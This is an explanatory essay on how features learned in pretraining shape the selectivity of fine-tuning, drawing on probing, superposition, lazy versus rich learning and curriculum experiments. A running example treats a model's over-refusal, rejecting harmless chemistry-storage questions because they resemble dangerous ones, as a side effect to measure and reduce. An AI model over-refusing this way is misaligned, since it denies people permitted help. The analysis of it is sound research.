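# How Representations Learned in Pretraining Limit What Post-Training Can Distinguish

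## What does it mean for a base model to have or lack a distinction?

A large language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Developers then train it on much less data to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This later training builds on the internal representations of text that the model learned in pretraining. If those representations don't clearly separate two things, it may be hard to train the model to treat them differently.

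Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions but answer safe ones that look similar. A question about which cleaning products to store apart and a request for a way to make toxic gas from cleaning products share a subject and much of their vocabulary. If the model's internal state differs between them in some usable way, the developer can tie refusal to that difference. Otherwise, teaching the model to refuse the request will tend to make it refuse the question as well.

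The developer wants high selectivity, which is the extent to which training changes the intended behaviour while leaving similar behaviour alone. Suppose training raises refusals of dangerous questions from 10% to 95%, but refusals of safe questions that resemble them only from 2% to 3%. This training is selective. If refusals of the safe questions had risen to 60%, the model would be over-refusing, which means rejecting harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A test made up only of dangerous questions would not reveal this. Anyone can measure selectivity by asking the model questions, but predicting it in advance requires examining the model's internals.

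### Stages of training, and what is inside a model

Pretraining often ends with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data, and the result is a base model. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies examples of good replies and the model learns to predict them, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. These methods usually adjust the weights that pretraining set.

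A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a list of numbers called activations, typically a few thousand numbers long. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Every layer takes the list as input and adds to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and blocks called MLPs, whose hidden units are the model's neurons, add the rest.

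A feature direction is a direction in this space along which the model encodes one property, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers usually look for one with a linear probe, a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not, ran them through small language models and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They fitted a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The more accurate a probe is on the test texts, the better that head separates toxic text from the rest.

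Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues steered the top thirty heads at three strengths.

Probe scores need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probing and other interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network still preserves traces of the words in its input, which a probe can detect. So a developer who probes for dangerous chemistry should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two scores.

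### Three positions a distinction can be in

Models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions. The standard account of how they manage it is superposition: the model packs in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. (Past a certain number of features some overlap is unavoidable, and a result called the Welch bound gives the minimum.) Li and colleagues measure the overlap feature by feature. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

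$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the largest absolute cosine between that direction and any other. The absolute value is there because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones: nobody can turn up politeness without turning down rudeness.

The measure depends on which other features the researcher includes. Nobody has a full list of features for a large model, so any measured value is a lower bound. The measure also depends on how the researcher finds the directions. Li and colleagues mention two ways, using the weights of a probe or the average activation for a feature, and these can give different directions.

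In a base model, the distinction between dangerous and safe chemistry questions can be *unreadable*, *readable but entangled*, or *separate*. It is unreadable if no simple probe sorts the two kinds of question better than the baseline does. It is entangled if a probe succeeds but the direction it finds lies close to another one, perhaps the direction for any mention of poisons. It is separate if the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for everything else the developer cares about. The model may not use even a separate distinction, since probes sometimes succeed where the model's own answers fail.

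### Unreadable does not mean lost

When no probe can find a distinction, the model may still have kept the information needed to draw it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, almost surely maps different prompts to different activations at the last token. This holds even though the network's normalisation steps discard scale and attention blends many tokens into one sum.

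For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a page. The distance can't be zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. This remains true after training by gradient descent, because each step stretches and bends the space of weights but, again outside a set of measure zero, never flattens a region with volume into one without.

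Nikolaou and colleagues then ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations of every token at one layer, by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and two tokens with identical embeddings would collide. Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, might also cause collisions.

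Injectivity means that if two questions differ in wording, the difference survives somewhere in the activations, and a powerful enough classifier could use it. This helps the chemistry developer less than it seems to, since injectivity holds even for a network with random weights, which has no concept of danger. The classifier might have to do all the understanding on its own. If two people type identical words for different purposes, no representation of the words will separate them.

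In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked when a researcher may say that a network implements a given algorithm. The usual test is to swap internal values between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They proved that, under assumptions that include injectivity, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiment, a sentence mentions two people and the model must finish it with the right name. With flexible maps, language models with random weights passed the swap test 100% of the time, although they could not do the task.

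The more useful finding was that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler over the course of training. This suggests that pretraining doesn't add to the information a model keeps about its input, but does make some of it simple enough for simple maps to extract. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in a footnote, which says that research has concentrated on "easy-to-access information" because the representation preserves everything in the input.

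A base model lacks a distinction when the distinction is hard to access, and how hard it is depends on the method used to read it from the model's activations. A linear probe may fail at an early layer but succeed at a later one, because the layers in between have done some of the computation.

### What overlap costs

When a distinction is readable but entangled, simple geometry shows how much the weights must change for the model to act on it. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is a weighted sum of its activations, and training changes the weights by a vector $\Delta$. Let dangerous questions produce activations along a unit direction $u$ and safe look-alikes along a unit direction $v$, with cosine $u \cdot v = c$. Training changes the refusal score of a dangerous question by $u \cdot \Delta$ and that of a safe one by $v \cdot \Delta$. The developer wants $u \cdot \Delta = 1$ and $v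 \cdot \Delta = 0$.

The obvious update is $\Delta = u$. It raises the score of dangerous questions by 1, as it should, and the score of safe ones by $c$. At $c = 0.8$, safe questions get 80% of a push that was not meant for them. To avoid this, take away the part of $u$ that lies along $v$. What remains, $u - cv$, is perpendicular to $v$, but its product with $u$ is only $1 - c^2$, so it needs scaling up:

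$$\Delta = \frac{u - cv}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}.$$

$\Delta$ is the shortest update that meets both conditions, because any other update that meets them is $\Delta$ plus a vector perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, which makes it longer. The last column below gives the largest change the update can cause on safe questions if the developer's estimate of $v$ is off by one degree.

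| Cosine $c$ | Angle between directions | Length of smallest selective update | Leak from a one-degree error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 7.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 22 | 0.39 |

Over most of its range, overlap between two directions lengthens the update only modestly. At a cosine of 0.8, the update is two thirds longer than it would be with no overlap. The length rises steeply as $c$ approaches $1$ or $-1$. With two directions, the task is impossible only at those two values, where the directions lie on the same line and the developer's two demands contradict each other.

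The same algebra applies to steering, except that $\Delta$ is added to the activations instead of the weights. If the training data contains only dangerous questions, gradient descent in this simple model moves along $u$, which produces the side effect. It finds the selective update only if the data also includes safe questions, and the number of steps it needs grows roughly as $(1+c)/(1-c)$, a ratio that is 9 at $c = 0.8$ and 199 at $c = 0.99$. A developer who stops training early gets a model that over-refuses, even though it could have learned to refuse more selectively.

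A developer usually has more than one behaviour to protect, which can make a selective update impossible even when no two directions are strongly entangled. For example, if three directions are evenly spaced in a plane, each pair has an entanglement of only 0.5. But an update that leaves two of them alone has to be perpendicular to both, and the only such update in a plane is zero. In general, a selective update exists only if the target direction is not a linear combination of the directions to protect. With more features than dimensions, protecting all the others at once is normally impossible, so the developer has to choose which ones to protect.

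The other complication is that real networks are not linear. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained a pair of vectors that each steer for one task but, when summed, steer for an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so they show that networks can respond to directions like this, not that they commonly do. Hewitt replies that the other ways of finding directions are no more natural. Nonlinearity may reduce selectivity, because perpendicular directions can still interfere in later layers. It may also allow separate behaviour along a shared direction, if the network responds differently to two strengths of the same vector. The table is therefore best read as a first approximation.

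### Do neurons mix concepts?

Much of the worry about entanglement came from studies of single neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations using a larger set of units, each responding to fewer unrelated things.

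*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field has misread its evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on the threshold for "one thing".

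Other studies have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined what activates it. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

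*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, though it also reports that some neurons are genuinely mixed. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The reply doesn't test the 90% estimate.

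Even if Cammarata is right, the cosine arithmetic would still hold, because it concerns directions in the residual stream, and a neuron with one job still has to write its result there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. The largest Gemma 3 model has a stream of a few thousand dimensions, so 286,000 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in it, even if each neuron has only one job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, likewise point out that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through low-dimensional projections.

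Training can fail to be selective even when a neuron's output is coherent. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Training that weakened this neuron to stop a model from discussing the tool would also weaken, at least slightly, the model's answer about the Gospel.

On the superposition account, a model with too little capacity represents unrelated things together, so a developer should expect arbitrary side effects. But when Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, a single neuron that covered cars of every kind in a small network split into neurons for particular cars in a larger one. If language models behave the same way, the chemistry developer's trouble would come from the model having one neuron for hazardous chemicals in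 general, without separate ones for storing them and making them. A larger base model might have learned that distinction, but subtracting one vector from another can't recover it if the model doesn't represent it in a readable form.

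## Why would fine-tuning reuse old features before learning new ones?

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so in principle it could build a feature that pretraining never produced, but often it doesn't have to. Suppose the chemistry developer trains on a few thousand dangerous questions, each paired with a refusal. A model would fit this data perfectly if it refused every request to make something harmful, refused whenever a hazardous chemical came up, or refused everything. Since the data fits all three rules, which one the model learns depends on the training process's tendency to favor some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

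Theory and experiments on small networks suggest that fine-tuning is biased towards reusing features that are already strong. The size of this bias depends on whether fine-tuning changes the features themselves or only the weight the model gives each one.

### Lazy and rich learning

In *lazy* learning, the weights move so little that the network's output changes almost linearly with them. If $\theta_0$ is the list of weights at the start and $\theta$ the list later on, the output for an input $x$ is

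$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. In the lazy regime, these entries act as fixed features, and training only sets how much each one counts. In *rich* learning, the features themselves change to suit the task.

The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients for two inputs. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. If one input is a dangerous question and the other a safe one, the kernel determines how much training the model to refuse the dangerous question also pushes it towards refusing the safe one, much as the cosine does for two overlapping directions. This effect stays as pretraining left it in lazy learning, but can shrink or grow during training in rich learning.

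Lazy networks can do poorly on tasks that rich networks learn well. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained small networks to judge whether two symbols were the same or different. The lazy networks relied on statistical associations that took a lot of data to learn, while the rich ones reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough symbols.

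The split between lazy and rich learning is crude. Researchers diagnose it from how far the weights move, which neurons become active or how much the kernel changes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) objects that the label "rich" covers very different kinds of feature learning. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. Fine-tuning might be an exception, since it starts from weights that are already useful.

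### A network simple enough to solve

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out what fine-tuning does to a diagonal linear network. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_d \beta_d x_d$, and each input stands for one feature. Unlike in ordinary regression, every weight is a product, $\beta_d = v_d w_d$, where $w_d$ belongs to the first layer and $v_d$ to the readout. (The full version gives each feature a second pair of weights with the opposite sign, so that the network can start at an output of zero without getting stuck there.)

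The product matters because gradient descent changes $v_d$ in proportion to $w_d$, and $w_d$ in proportion to $v_d$. The weight $\beta_d$ therefore moves at a speed proportional to $w_d^2 + v_d^2$. If both factors start large, this speed barely changes during training, and learning is lazy. If both start near zero, the weight on a useful feature grows faster as it gets larger and outgrows the others, so the network ends up relying on a few features, as in rich learning.

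The network first learns a pretraining task until it makes no errors, which leaves each feature with a pretrained strength $|\beta_{PT,d}|$. Anguita and colleagues then keep what the first layer has learned, reset the readout weights to a fixed value $\gamma$, and train on a second task until there are again no errors. In the simplest case, the weights start pretraining tiny and equal in both layers, and $\gamma$ is zero. A feature with pretrained strength $s$ then enters fine-tuning with $w^2 = s$ and $v = 0$, so its initial learning speed is $s$. Fine-tuning therefore starts by changing mainly the features that mattered in pretraining and hardly moves the others at first.

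### What fine-tuning minimises

When there are fewer examples than features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the fine-tuning data. Anguita and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the setting with the smallest total penalty

$$Q(\beta)=\sum_d \frac{h_d}{4}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{2\beta_d}{h_d}\right),\qquad \phi(z)=1-\sqrt{1+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}(z),$$

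where $h_d$ is the head start of feature $d$:

$$h_d = 2c\,(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_{PT,d}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

Here $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number $\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and is positive if the first layer started out larger than the readout. When $c$ and $\gamma$ are tiny, $h_d$ is close to $2(1+\lambda)|\beta_{PT,d}|$, so the head start is proportional to pretrained strength.

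The function $\phi(z)$ is close to $z^2/2$ for small $z$ and grows only a little faster than $z$ for large $z$. A feature's penalty is therefore roughly quadratic if the required weight is small compared with the feature's head start, and roughly linear if the weight is much larger. At the extremes, the penalty becomes one of three familiar norms, up to constant factors.

| Limiting penalty | Formula | Settings that lead to it | Favours few features? | Depends on pretraining? |
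|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ norm | $\sum_d \lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | $\lambda$ near $-1$, $\gamma$ near 0 | Yes | No |
| Plain $\ell_2$ norm | $\sum_d \beta_d^2$ | $c$ or $\gamma$ very large | No | No |
| Weighted $\ell_2$ norm | $\sum_d \beta_d^2/\lvert\beta_{PT,d}\rvert$ | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 | No | Yes |

The $\ell_2$ norm squares each weight, so splitting a weight between two features gives a smaller norm than putting it all on one. Splitting doesn't reduce the $\ell_1$ norm, which is why its solutions use few features. With the plain $\ell_2$ norm, fine-tuning gains nothing from pretraining.

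A fourth regime lies between these extremes. In it, fine-tuning tends to reuse pretrained features, but only a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already found this regime in networks that begin pretraining with infinitesimal weights, and named it nested feature selection. It suits the chemistry developer's problem well, because refusing dangerous questions presumably requires only a few of the base model's features.

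But a network can't have the full benefit of both preferences. If a feature's fine-tuned weight rises by 1%, its penalty rises by between 1% (the $\ell_1$ norm) and 2% (either $\ell_2$ norm). Anguita and colleagues call this percentage the $\ell$-order. If the feature's pretrained strength rises by 1% instead, the penalty changes by between 0 and $-1$%, and this percentage is the pretraining dependence. The two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2 (Proposition 5.1), so the ideal combination, an $\ell$-order of 1 with a dependence of $-1$, is impossible because it adds up to 0.

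This happens because the head start $h_d$ appears twice in each term of the formula, once as a multiplier and once as a divisor inside $\phi$. If $\phi$ were exactly linear, the two would cancel and the term would not depend on pretraining. If $\phi$ is quadratic, one factor of $h_d$ remains in the denominator. For example, when the initial weights are tiny and a feature's fine-tuned weight equals its pretrained strength, $\lambda = 0$ gives an $\ell$-order of 1.89 and a dependence of $-0.89$, which is close to the weighted $\ell_2$ norm. With $\lambda = -0.99$, the values are 1.23 and $-0.23$.

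The value of $\lambda$ does not affect the solution that pretraining reaches. Two of these networks can give the same answer to every input after pretraining and still change differently when fine-tuned on the same data. If something similar is true of language models, a developer could not learn everything relevant about a base model by asking it questions.

### Two features that always coincide

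Suppose two features are present in every fine-tuning example, and the correct output is always 1. One has a pretrained strength of 1 and stands for any mention of a hazardous chemical. The other has a strength of 0.01 and stands for a request to make something harmful. Any weights with $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$ fit the data. Under the weighted $\ell_2$ norm, fine-tuning minimises

$$\frac{\beta_1^2}{1} + \frac{\beta_2^2}{0.01},$$

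and the minimum is where $\beta_1/1 = \beta_2/0.01$. This gives $\beta_1 = 0.99$ and $\beta_2 = 0.01$, so the strong feature gets 99% of the weight. Under the plain $\ell_2$ norm, each would get 50%. A question about storing cleaning products has the first feature but not the second, so its refusal score is 0.99 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

The $\ell_1$ norm gives every split between two positive weights the same penalty of 1, so the full penalty determines how features that always coincide share the weight. They share it in proportion to their head starts, whether learning is lazy or rich. If the weights before pretraining were tiny and $\gamma$ is zero, the split is 99 to 1 for any $\lambda$ above $-1$. With $c = 1$, it is only 55 to 45, because large initial weights give both features nearly the same head start.

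If we add one storage question with a correct output of 0, the penalty no longer matters, because only one solution fits the data. The question contains only the strong feature, so $\beta_1$ must be 0 and $\beta_2$ must be 1. The bias affects the result only when several solutions fit the data, and a single well-chosen example can rule out all but one.

This may take a long time, however. Suppose the first layer stays frozen at its pretrained values and a tenth of the examples are storage questions. The refusal score for storage questions first climbs to about 0.9 and then falls, but the fall takes about 1,100 times as long as the climb. If the two features had been equally strong, it would have taken about 38 times as long. In rich learning, the model would learn the weak feature faster as the feature grew, so the delay would be shorter. As with overlapping directions, stopping training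 too early leaves a model that over-refuses.

If pretraining never used the second feature, the weighted $\ell_2$ norm would divide by zero and rule it out, but the full penalty does not. With balanced layers and $c = 0.001$, the penalty for giving an unused feature a weight of 1 is about 13 times the penalty for giving that weight to a feature of pretrained strength 1. With $c$ a thousand times smaller, it is about 27 times. Fine-tuning will therefore use an unused feature when fitting the data requires it, but not when an old feature fits equally well. This preference may partly explain why the effects of training on a narrow fault can spread to other behaviour.

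Learning a new feature is probably harder in a real network than these figures suggest. In a diagonal network, every feature is already present as an input, so learning a new one only means raising its weight from zero. A language model that has no feature for harmful requests would have to compute one from other features.

### Tests on images and arithmetic

The best regime depends on how the two tasks relate. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error after fine-tuning and confirmed the results by training diagonal networks with 5,000 features. The weighted $\ell_2$ regime did best when the second task used exactly the features of the first. When the tasks had no features in common, a regime close to the $\ell_1$ norm did best. The intermediate regime did best when the second task used a small subset of the old features. If pretraining had too little data to learn its task properly, a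 negative $\lambda$ could help even when the tasks shared all their features, because it let fine-tuning correct those features.

They then pretrained a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. They repeated this with different random choices of classes. To imitate a negative $\lambda$, they shrank the initial weights of the early layers. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. Larger initial weights throughout the network lowered accuracy. A smaller readout at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate sample sizes.

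To check whether the network was selecting among old features, they measured its activations before and after fine-tuning. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations occupy. If $\mu_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction, the ratio is $(\sum_i \mu_i)^2 / \sum_i \mu_i^2$, which equals $n$ when the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions. The effective number of shared dimensions estimates how many directions two sets of activations have in common. Nested feature selection should lower the participation ratio and leave directions that are nearly all old. All three interventions produced this pattern in the last layer, though more clearly in some cases than in others. The overlap with the old directions is stronger evidence than the drop in the ratio, because telling two classes apart needs only one direction, whether old or new.

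Smaller early layers still helped with a different optimiser and with a split of 60 classes to 40. They also helped when the second task was to distinguish two digits in photographs of house numbers, which have less in common with the pretraining images.

In the arithmetic test, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a transformer with one hidden layer to add and multiply modulo 33, 145 and 194, giving the remainder after division by each number. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli: the three old ones, three new ones that shared prime factors with the old ones, and three with only new prime factors. One modulus with shared factors was 87, which is 3 × 29; 3 is a factor of 33, and 29 is a factor of 145. Smaller initial embedding weights generally helped here too. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder than the rest, as one would expect if the model could learn a new task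 by combining old features but had trouble when those features were missing.

Lippl and Lindsey had earlier run a similar image experiment on ResNets and vision transformers. Their ResNet showed nested feature selection only after they shrank its weights between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their vision transformer showed signs of it without any adjustment, and scaling its weights up or down made it less accurate. Language models are also transformers, which is a mild reason to expect them to start out in the nested feature selection regime.

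It is only a mild reason, because none of these experiments involved a language model. The theory covers a linear network in which every feature has its own coordinate, so it leaves out superposition. Its error calculations rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general, though the penalty formula doesn't depend on it. The network also starts fine-tuning with an output of zero, whereas a language model starts with a lot of existing behaviour. Lippl and Lindsey's results for slightly more realistic networks with ReLU units suggest that fine-tuning can also reuse a feature by rotating it. Pretraining still helped when the old and new features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, provided that the features had similar magnitudes in the two tasks.

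### Extractability in language models

The two-feature example closely resembles an experiment on language models from five years earlier. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) first discusses a puzzling failure in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. When fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same. The fine-tuned model didn't use the difference in who followed whom, even though probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

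Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on the feature's *extractability*, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect it. They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the model's representations. The faster a classifier becomes accurate, the fewer bits are needed.

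Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of artificial English sentences to train models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each dataset paired a target feature that always gives the right answer, such as agreement between verb and subject, with a spurious one that usually does, such as a singular noun just before the verb. In the first 2,000 examples, the two features were either both present or both absent. The researchers then mixed in sentences with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect at the task.

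The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer of these separating examples a model needed. The rank correlation was $-0.82$ for BERT, $-0.67$ for T5 and $-0.50$ for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models relied on it even without separating examples. The two-feature calculation has the same pattern, with pretrained strength in place of extractability.

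Lovering and colleagues say that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause. Their measurement is also somewhat circular. They train the whole model when measuring description length, so extractability partly measures how fast fine-tuning can learn a feature, rather than what a linear probe would find in the base model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the test to reinforcement learning and found the bias stated in its title.

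These experiments are less encouraging than the theory in one respect. Lovering and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of numbers. When the target was as easy to detect as the spurious feature, a 0.1% rate of separating examples was enough to stop the network from relying on the spurious feature. When the target was much harder to detect (whether the first number equalled the last), the network kept relying on the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples counted against it. Lovering and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if a feature isn't extractable enough after pretraining.

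A useful feature may be weak because pretraining had an easier substitute. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the same label, training may mainly strengthen the one that is easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes even if a harder one predicts the label better. The neglected features often remain partly decodable. In the terms used for the chemistry developer's model, they are readable but have little head start.

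### Is language-model fine-tuning lazy?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier that used only the pretrained model's fixed gradient features. The 14 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, had 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, the fixed features consistently performed comparably to fine-tuning. On 8 of those, fine-tuning also looked lazy. The criteria for laziness were fairly loose, requiring the linear approximation to recover half of the improvement and the gradient features to stay roughly the same.

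Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was ___" after a review. Without such a prompt, the fixed features trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap was otherwise about 3. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, fine-tuning becomes lazy in very wide networks if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task. The fixed features failed on some tasks, including classifying questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per label, they scored 56% on that task and fine-tuning scored 80%. So fine-tuning may be lazy when the task resembles pretraining and richer when it doesn't.

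More recent evidence suggests that a developer has some control over how closely fine-tuning follows its linear approximation. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values and proved that this limits how far fine-tuning can drift from the approximation. In their main experiments, also on RoBERTa-base, they trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. At a penalty strength of 10, accuracy was 79.6% on a grammar task, against 79.7% without the penalty, and 91.2% on a sentiment task, against 91.6%. At a strength of 50, it fell to 74.6% and 89.3%. On the sentiment task, though, a weak penalty left the model further from the approximation than no penalty did.

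Keeping fine-tuning lazy might also protect behaviour that the training data don't cover. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that training the whole network can do worse than training only the readout when test inputs differ greatly from the training data. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs, so the new readout no longer suits those other inputs. Features specialised for one kind of input may be less affected. Training the readout first and the rest afterwards improved accuracy on inputs both like and unlike the training data.

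This seems to conflict with Anguita and colleagues' advice to start fine-tuning from a small readout, perhaps because each measured something different. Their networks did better on new examples of the fine-tuning task, whereas selectivity concerns inputs that the developer left out. Rich fine-tuning could improve performance on new examples while harming selectivity.

None of these experiments resembles the long post-training of a current assistant, so they can't establish which regime that training is in. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel from 32 training examples of the sentiment task in 63 seconds, while fine-tuning took 794 seconds. If fine-tuning is close to lazy, a developer could run the same calculation on pairs of dangerous and safe questions before any training, to estimate how much teaching the model to refuse the dangerous ones will also push it towards refusing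 the safe ones.

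## Does mixing two tasks in pretraining make later fine-tuning less selective?

Fine-tuning tends to reuse what a network learned in pretraining, so its side effects should depend on whether two behaviours rely on separate parts of the network or a shared one. The order of the pretraining data may influence this. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* by training small transformers from scratch on two conflicting tasks. They gave some models an even mixture of the tasks throughout and others mostly one task at the start. They then trained each model to refuse one task and measured how often it refused the other.

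### Two copying tasks

In both tasks, the model sees four strings of five letters, each followed by a colon and an answer, and then a fifth string whose answer it has to supply. A *copy-first* sequence looks like this:

`kqzbn:k   fhdsi:f   owrxc:o   vutpl:v   jaegm:`

The answer is j, because each example gives the first letter of its string. In a *copy-last* sequence, the examples give last letters, so the answer to the same final string would be m. The task isn't named in the sequence, so the model has to infer it from the four examples.

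The networks had two layers, each with an attention block and an MLP. In the *balanced* curriculum, half of the sequences came from each task throughout training. In the *imbalanced* curriculum, 90% of sequences came from the copy-last task for the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data). That share then fell steadily to 50% by epoch 90 and stayed there for the last 30 epochs.

All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences from both tasks, compared with only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. The other 78 soon reached 50% accuracy by copying either the first or the last letter at random, and then mostly memorised the 20,000 training sequences. Their error on those sequences kept falling, but they got no better at new ones. When Bruijns and colleagues drew fresh sequences every epoch, so that memorising would not help,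 19 of 20 imbalanced models still learned both tasks, but none of the 20 balanced models did.

The imbalanced models first learned to copy last letters and learned the other task later, while the balanced models that succeeded learned both at about the same time.

### Training the models to refuse one task

Bruijns and colleagues trained each model to refuse one task by passing three times over 20,000 new sequences. Nine tenths of these came from the task the model should refuse, with a refusal token in place of the correct letter. The other tenth came from the task it should keep doing, with the normal answers. They left out the 78 balanced models that had never learned both tasks.

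Both groups learned to refuse the intended task. The imbalanced models rarely refused the other task at any point, whichever task they were learning to refuse. The balanced models often refused the other task early in fine-tuning but did so less often as training continued, and their accuracy on it fell and then recovered.

The spillover faded, so entanglement seems to have delayed selective refusal in these models without preventing it. The balanced models needed more training to learn it, as the simple linear model predicts for overlapping directions.

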